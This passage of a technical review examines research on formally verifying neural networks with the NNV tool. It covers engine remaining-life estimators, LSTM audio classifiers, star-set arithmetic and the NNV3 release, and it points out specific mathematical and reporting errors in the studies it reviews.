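| 5 | 13 / 13 | 8 / 12.64 | 13 / 13 |

The PR of 13 mostly reflects inaccurate predictions rather than the fragility such a score would normally suggest. Pal and colleagues acknowledge this in general terms. The network's typical error, measured as the root mean square, is 17.02 cycles, more than the 10 allowed.

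With noise at the last step, PR and POR are both exactly 13, so the computed range lay completely inside the limits at 13 steps and completely outside at the other 87. Because the analysis is sound, each range also contains the network's estimate for the undisturbed signal. The network was therefore wrong by more than 10 cycles at 87 of the 100 steps even without noise, and it passed every last-step test at the 13 steps where its estimate was within 10 cycles.

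Only noise in sensor 2 at all 30 steps affected the results. At the highest noise level, NNV could prove eight of the 13 accurate estimates robust. The other five are unknown, but the POR of 12.64 shows that most of their computed ranges still lay inside the limits.

The general definition of robustness that Pal uses requires a network's output for a disturbed input to stay close to its output for the original input. The experiment instead compares the output with the engine's true remaining life. This is sensible for maintenance, but it combines accuracy and robustness in one score. Reporting the error on undisturbed signals alongside PR would separate them.

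The amount of noise used in the tests is also unclear. Pal and colleagues give the levels as 0.1%, 0.5% and 1% in their text but 1%, 2.5% and 5% in their table, and Pal's dissertation keeps both versions. The larger values are more likely to be correct because they also appear in a plot caption.

Percentages of the mean are hard to interpret for this engine. In the plotted data, sensor 2 reads roughly 642 to 644, so a 1% change would be about 6.4, more than the sensor's whole plotted variation. But the network receives normalised data, from which the mean has been subtracted, so 1% of the normalised mean would be close to zero. Pal and colleagues don't specify which mean they used.

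Average run times were about 1.1 to 1.3 seconds with noise in sensor 2 at the last step, 10 to 11 seconds with noise in all features at the last step, and 33 to 108 seconds with noise in sensor 2 at all steps. Pal and colleagues left out the test with noise in all features at all steps, which would have had 510 varying readings. They cite the computation it would need and argue that noise is unlikely to affect every feature of an industrial system for long. They had run the equivalent test on the battery, where the network's structure made it redundant. On the engine, it could have shown how disturbances build up over time.

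### Should the estimated life ever rise?

An engine that is not repaired only gets closer to failure, so its estimated remaining life should fall steadily. Pal and colleagues call this property *monotonicity*. They require that a small increase in the input reading not raise the estimate and that a small decrease not lower it.

Their formula has a logical error. It requires that for every changed input x′ there is some distance δ such that the condition holds if x′ is within δ of the original input. One can always choose a δ too small to include x′, so every network satisfies the formula. They presumably meant to fix δ first and then require the condition to hold for every input within that distance.

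In the experiment, Pal and colleagues instead fit a straight line to the previous and newest bounds on the estimated life, and they treat its downward slope as a guarantee that the estimate decreases. A falling line shows only the overall trend. For example, the values 10, 8, 9 and 5 have a fitted slope of −1.4, although the third is higher than the second. One could prove a steady decrease by checking that the highest possible estimate at each step is no greater than the lowest possible estimate at the step before.

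Pal and colleagues cite a 2023 report by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace for the mathematics of monotonicity. According to EASA's summary page for the report, *IPC Project ForMuLA*, the partners applied formal methods to a network that estimates the remaining life of bearings in airborne equipment. Ground crews use the estimates to plan maintenance. EASA concluded that such methods can help show that a network meets certification objectives for stability, robustness and intended behaviour, but that the tools need further development before they can handle larger models.

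In *Remaining Useful Life Predictor for Aircraft Equipment* (2024), Kirov and Rollini turned a bearing-life estimator of this kind into a public benchmark. They cite the MathWorks example from which Pal and colleagues adapted their engine network. They specify stability and monotonicity as formal properties in the standard format of the VNN-COMP competition, so different tools can attempt the same proofs. Ladner and colleagues report that VNN-COMP still used the benchmark in 2026, with input changes of 5% to 40%.

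## Audio classifiers, new layers for NNV and their later use

Unlike the battery and engine networks, recurrent networks carry a memory forward as they process a signal. One kind of recurrent layer, long short-term memory (LSTM), learns what to keep and what to discard at each time step. Pal and Johnson (2023), in *Formal Verification of Long Short-Term Memory based Audio Classifiers*, applied NNV to three sound classifiers with LSTM layers. Pal's dissertation repeats the study and explains how she added LSTM and several other layers to the tool.

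### Three colours of noise and nine speakers

The first classifier distinguishes white, pink and brown noise, which differ in how much of their power lies at low frequencies. Pal and Johnson generated 1,000 half-second signals of each kind in MATLAB and used 800 of each for training. The network's inputs are two features of the signal's frequency spectrum, measured over time: the centroid, which is roughly the average frequency, and the slope.

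The other two classifiers use the same public collection of 640 recordings, in which nine men pronounce two Japanese vowels in succession. Each recording has 7 to 29 time steps, with 12 numbers per step that summarise the sound. The nine output classes must be the speakers, since there are nine men and only two vowels, although Pal and Johnson describe the classes as vowels. One classifier is a plain LSTM network, and the other, CNN+LSTM, has convolution layers before the LSTM layer.

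| Network | Task | Accuracy (%) | Total run time per test (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Noise colour | 100 | 0.25–0.31 |
| LSTM | Speaker | 93.51 | 0.99–1.15 |
| CNN+LSTM | Speaker | 96.49 | 3.91–5.50 |

The disturbances follow the same four patterns as in the battery and engine study, but their size is 50% to 90% of the mean instead of at most 10%. They also apply to the extracted features, not to the sound itself. Background noise in a real recording would change several features together, so a separate limit on each feature doesn't translate into a limit on how loud the noise may be.

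PR is now the percentage of test sequences that pass, whereas the earlier signal studies counted time steps. A sequence passes if the lowest possible score of the correct class is at least as high as the highest possible score of every other class. This test is stricter than necessary. For example, if the correct class scores 1 + α and another class scores 0.5 + α, with α between −1 and 1, the correct class always scores 0.5 higher. But their ranges, 0 to 2 and −0.5 to 1.5, overlap, so the sequence fails. A star set preserves the shared α, so a linear program on the difference between the scores would have proved the property.

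The table gives PR in percent. The speaker columns are for noise at all time steps.

| Noise (% of mean) | Noise colour, one step | Noise colour, all steps | Speaker LSTM, one feature | Speaker LSTM, all features | Speaker CNN+LSTM, one feature | Speaker CNN+LSTM, all features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98 | 80.33 | 68.21 | 74.86 | 49.13 | 65.89 |
| 60 | 96 | 71.67 | 60.40 | 50.29 | 40.75 | 43.64 |
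| 70 | 94 | 25.67 | 50.29 | 27.17 | 34.68 | 18.78 |
| 80 | 85.33 | 12.33 | 43.93 | 13.01 | 30.63 | 3.17 |
| 90 | 63.33 | 8.33 | 39.02 | 8.38 | 26.58 | 0 |

For the noise-colour network, disturbing one feature or both gave identical results. Pal and Johnson attribute this to the first feature dominating the decision. Noise at a single time step hardly affected the speaker networks. The LSTM stayed at 100% throughout, and the CNN+LSTM stayed at 96.82% with noise in one feature and about 97% with noise in all features.

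The constant 96.82% may come from testing the CNN+LSTM on the recordings chosen for the LSTM. Pal and Johnson meant to test each network only on recordings it classifies correctly, which would be 346 for the LSTM and 357 for the CNN+LSTM. But the CNN+LSTM percentages correspond to whole numbers of recordings only if the total is 346. If Pal and Johnson did reuse the LSTM's list, the 11 recordings that fail at every noise level could be ones that the CNN+LSTM gets wrong even without noise.

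A more serious oddity is that disturbing more features sometimes gave a better score. At 50% noise, 259 recordings passed on the speaker LSTM with all 12 features disturbed, but only 236 with just the first feature disturbed. The CNN+LSTM shows the same reversal at 50% and 60%. If both tests change the first feature by the same amount, as the definitions imply, a network that withstands noise in every feature must also withstand it in the first alone, so an exact analysis could not have produced these numbers. The cause is probably how NNV handles the LSTM layer.

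### Inside an LSTM layer

At each time step, the layer combines the new input x with its own previous output h to compute four quantities. Three are *gates*, which use the sigmoid function and so lie between 0 and 1: the forget gate f, the input gate i and the output gate o. The fourth, g, is the candidate for new memory. It uses the tanh function and lies between −1 and 1. For example,

iₜ = sigmoid(Wxₜ + Rhₜ₋₁ + b),

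and the other three have the same form with their own weights. The layer then updates its memory m and its output:

mₜ = fₜ × mₜ₋₁ + iₜ × gₜ

hₜ = oₜ × tanh(mₜ)

The multiplications are element by element. A forget gate near 1 keeps the old memory, and one near 0 erases it.

A star set passes exactly through the weighted sums inside the brackets, but not through sigmoid and tanh, which are curved. A verifier can enclose each curve between two straight lines over the neuron's input range, as the triangle encloses a ReLU. Splitting the range makes the lines fit better but never exactly. The 2023 paper therefore can't be right to attribute its results for these networks to "exact-star" analysis. The dissertation has the same numbers but attributes them to over-approximate analysis, and proposes exact analysis as a next step.

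The multiplications are the main difficulty. Tran, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Star Reachability*, had already extended star sets to simple recurrent networks, which have no gates and so never multiply two uncertain quantities. Pal needed a rule for the product of two star sets, and her two publications give different ones. Her 2023 publication stacks the basis vectors of both sets in one larger matrix, which represents the two sets side by side rather than their product. Her dissertation multiplies the centres together and the basis vectors together.

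A small example shows that the dissertation's rule is also wrong. If two quantities both equal 2 + α, with α between −1 and 1, each lies between 1 and 3, and their product, 4 + 4α + α², runs from 1 to 9. The rule keeps the 4 and replaces the rest with α, giving a range of 3 to 5. That range leaves out most of the possible values, so the rule isn't sound. Pal does recognise that the general case leads to quadratic constraints, which take too much time and memory.

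To avoid them, Pal has NNV run the LSTM layer once with every input at its lower bound and once with every input at its upper bound, and takes the two results as the bounds on the output. She calls this an over-approximation but gives no proof that it contains every output. It does so only if raising an input never lowers an output, and a layer with negative weights usually violates that condition.

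The shortcut can miss possible outputs even in an LSTM with one memory cell, initially 0, and two inputs between −1 and 1. Suppose all three gates stay at 0.5 and g = tanh(x₁ − x₂). The output is 0 when both inputs are −1 and when both are 1, so the shortcut gives a range containing only 0. But with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, the output is about 0.22. If only x₁ varies and x₂ stays at 0, the shortcut gives a range of about −0.18 to 0.18. Varying the second input as well shrinks the computed range because the shortcut moves both inputs together and their effects cancel. The same effect would explain why some recordings passed with noise in all features and failed with noise in one.

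The run times point the same way. In the battery study, noise at every time step took far longer to analyse than noise at the last step. Here the time barely changed, although the number of varying readings went from 1 to as many as 348. Running a layer twice takes the same time however many readings vary. Pal and Johnson found the run times peculiar and left them for later study. (The plots also show totals about 100 times larger than the tables do for the same tests, so one of the two has the wrong scale.)

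If the audio experiments used the shortcut, their percentages aren't proofs of robustness, because a recording that passed may still have a disturbed version that the network assigns to the wrong speaker.

### Sound bounds and growing errors

Sound methods for LSTMs existed before the audio study. Lin, Chen and colleagues review several in *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (2026). One is Prover, a 2021 tool that Pal and Johnson don't discuss in their survey of related work. If x and y each have a known range, the product sigmoid(x) × tanh(y) forms a curved surface over a rectangle. Prover uses sample points to choose one plane above the surface and another below it, then makes the bounds sound by shifting any plane that cuts the surface.

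Lin, Chen and colleagues choose both planes together by minimising a combination of the volume and surface area of the solid between them. They report higher verification accuracy than Prover on tasks that include speech recognition. One of their two speech datasets has 105,829 recordings in 35 classes, so formally sound analysis of LSTMs is feasible on more demanding audio than Pal and Johnson used.

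Glunt, Siefert and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Functional Decomposition for Hybrid Zonotope Over-approximations with Application to LSTM Networks*, avoid two-variable products altogether with the identity

xy = ¼(x + y)² − ¼(x − y)².

Only squares of single quantities remain, and those are easier to enclose, but the method needs many variables. A single time step of an LSTM with five memory cells and one input took 8,841 continuous variables and 4,295 binary ones. Glunt and colleagues credit the star-set analysis of LSTMs to a 2025 paper by Choi, Tran and others, and don't cite Pal and Johnson.

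Sound bounds become looser over a long sequence, because each step starts from the overestimated memory of the step before. If the analysis overestimates the new information by 0.01 at every step and the forget gate stays at 0.9, the excess in the memory reaches about 0.095 after 29 steps, the length of the longest speaker recording. This is nearly ten times the error of one step. The excess can grow faster in practice, because the output also feeds back into the gates.

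Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, reduce this build-up by splitting the ranges of selected neurons at zero, starting with early time steps because their errors affect all later steps. In their worked example, the correct class scores at least 0.18 and a rival at most 0.21, so the proof fails. After one split at the first time step, these bounds become 0.23 and 0.19 in one half and 0.27 and 0.17 in the other, so the proof succeeds. Each further split can double the number of cases. Their experiments cover simple recurrent networks, not LSTMs.

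### Sequence inputs and skip connections

Pal's other additions to NNV involve only linear operations. One is support for MATLAB's *sequence input layer*, which accepts signals of any length and normalises them. The battery and engine study relies on this layer to support variable-length signals.

She also added two layers for *skip connections*, which carry one layer's output directly to a later layer and help very deep networks train. ResNet, a family of image classifiers, adds the skipped output to the later one. U-Net, a segmentation network for medical images, keeps the two as separate channels, which restores detail lost when the network shrank the image. DenseNet passes the outputs of all earlier layers to each layer in this way, so L layers have L(L + 1)/2 connections.

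To add two stars, Pal adds their centres and adds their basis vectors in pairs. This is correct if both stars use the same weights α, as they should when both branches of the network start from the same input. For example, if one branch computes x and the other −x, the rule correctly gives 0. However, Pal justifies the rule by the Minkowski sum, which treats the two sets as independent and would give −2 to 2 for x between −1 and 1. The rule would be unsound for independent sets, so the software has to match the weights correctly, including any new ones that a ReLU layer introduces in one branch. Her formula also "adds" the two sets of constraints, when it should require both to hold.

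For concatenation she does the opposite and gives each set its own weights. The result is sound, but the analysis no longer tracks how the two halves are related. If a later layer subtracts one copy of x from another, the analysis again gives −2 to 2 instead of 0. The number of weights also grows with each concatenation, which is a particular problem for DenseNet.

### What NNV's third version uses

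*NNV3*, the September 2026 paper on the current version, has eleven authors, nine of them at Vanderbilt. Pal is not an author, but the paper cites the time-series study by Pal and colleagues as the source of NNV's support for variable-length, time-dependent networks. None of the 15 other tools in its comparison table has that support. Two of them handle recurrent networks, but only NNV allows the length of the analysed sequence to vary.

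*NNV3* reports no experiment with sequences of different lengths. Its overview of supported layers doesn't mention LSTM either, but this may not mean that LSTM is unsupported, because the overview also omits the addition layer that residual networks need, and the new version handles those networks. It proved a small residual network for digits robust on all 25 test images when every pixel could change by up to 8 brightness levels out of 255.

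Pal had proposed video as the next step for her work on signals. NNV now has a *VolumeStar*, a star set whose centre and basis vectors are whole videos. In *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and their co-authors tested it on a classifier of four-frame digit videos, using ten samples. NNV certified seven at each of three noise levels, the highest being 3 brightness levels out of 255, and took 36 to 38 seconds per sample on average. It could not decide the other three because of over-approximation.

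The same paper compares NNV with the AI Verification Library from MathWorks. (The company employs Pal, but *NNV3* doesn't connect her with the library.) On the Collins benchmark for remaining useful life, which Kirov and Rollini had published, the two tools had identical results:

| Tool | Verified | Violated | Unknown | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNV3 | 10 | 47 | 5 | 0.29 |
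| MathWorks library | 10 | 47 | 5 | 0.65 |

The benchmark uses fixed windows, so it doesn't test the variable-length support. It also doesn't distinguish the tools well, since three quarters of its properties are false and can be settled with a counterexample. On 40 aircraft collision-avoidance tasks, NNV's approximate analysis proved 19 properties, while the library, which offers only interval bounds for that kind of property, proved none.

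*NNV3* lists support for autoencoders as still in progress, although Pal and Johnson analysed a small fully connected autoencoder in 2022. Work on transformers has started, but NNV can't yet handle their attention layers.
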